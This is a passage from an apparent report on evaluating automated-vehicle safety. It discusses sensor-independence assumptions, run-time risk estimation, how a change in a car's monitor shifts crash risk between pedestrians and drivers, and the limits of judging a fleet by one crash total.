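Salako and Muhammad cite two ways to keep old evidence useful for longer. An assessor can carry over confidence from the previous version if there is good reason to believe the new one is better, but that belief is mistaken when an update is harmful. Alternatively, an operator can deploy in stages, using safe driving by a few cars to justify a larger deployment.

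### Data that companies keep to themselves

An operator that models its own fleet already has the records of stops, repairs and software versions, so secrecy is less of an obstacle for it than for suppliers, regulators and outside researchers. A modular model would let each company keep its raw data private and contribute only the results for its own part.

BMW's engineers show how much calculating a car's miss rate from tests of its sensors could reduce testing. In their example, 1,000 test encounters with pedestrians produce no misses by a camera, one by a lidar and two by a radar, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the car misses about one pedestrian in 91,000. Testing the complete car to the same level would take about 100,000 encounters.

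This saving disappears if the sensors share a weakness. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to all three, the car fails to detect about ten times as many people as the calculation predicts, and a test with 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such pedestrian. Suppliers would therefore have to disclose the circumstances in which their sensors fail, which they are least likely to share, as well as the failure rates.

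Modules can also be useful while a vehicle is driving. *ReSonAte* (2021) describes a method that combines models of component faults, run-time monitors and the environment into a continuously updated risk estimate. When a monitor raises an alarm, a diagnosis program can identify the probable fault, and the estimate changes accordingly. This resembles the mission-specific availability that the Bradford participants wanted, but it estimates the risk of harmful events, not the chance of completing a trip.

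### Who gains and who loses

In the illustrative model, switching to the less strict monitor causes, per billion hours, about 100 more crashes while the vehicle is driving and about 125 fewer while it is stopped. If the additional victims are mostly pedestrians and the people spared are mostly drivers who would have hit the stopped car, the switch shifts risk to pedestrians, which the lower total does not show.

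Koopman and Widen argue that a lower total than for human drivers is necessary but not sufficient. They would also require that:

- vulnerable or disadvantaged groups bear no additional risk
- the car almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a human
- the developer follows the industry's safety standards
- no single behaviour creates an unreasonable risk
- the developer deals with ethical questions such as who is accountable.

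US regulators already look at single behaviours, since they usually order recalls for specific dangerous behaviour and not for a poor overall crash rate.

Someone who looks only at a fleet's crash total can also credit the wrong part of the car. In an example from Koopman and Widen, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Switching on the automation makes the same car more dangerous. They call this a risk subsidy. A model that calculates the effect of each part could reveal it.

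They also want developers to count crashes regardless of blame. A robotaxi fleet might be hit from behind twice as often as human drivers are. Even if the following driver were at fault every time, the robotaxis' braking would probably have contributed to the higher rate. BMW excludes unpreventable crashes, which could hide such a pattern, so a developer would need to report the figures with and without that exclusion.

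These objections apply to judging a car by one number, but a joint model can produce several. These could include separate crash rates for pedestrians, passengers and following drivers, and the frequency and length of stops. Without such a model, the developer of the illustrative car would not know that the less strict monitor shifts risk between groups.

However, using several criteria can block any decision. A rule that no update may increase the risk to any group would forbid switching from the strict monitor to the less strict one, because that would increase the risk to pedestrians, and switching back, because that would increase the risk to following drivers. The developer would have to keep whichever setting it chose first. Comparing each group's risk with a fixed baseline, such as human driving, avoids this problem. If both settings pass for every group, the developer can use the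 total to choose between them.
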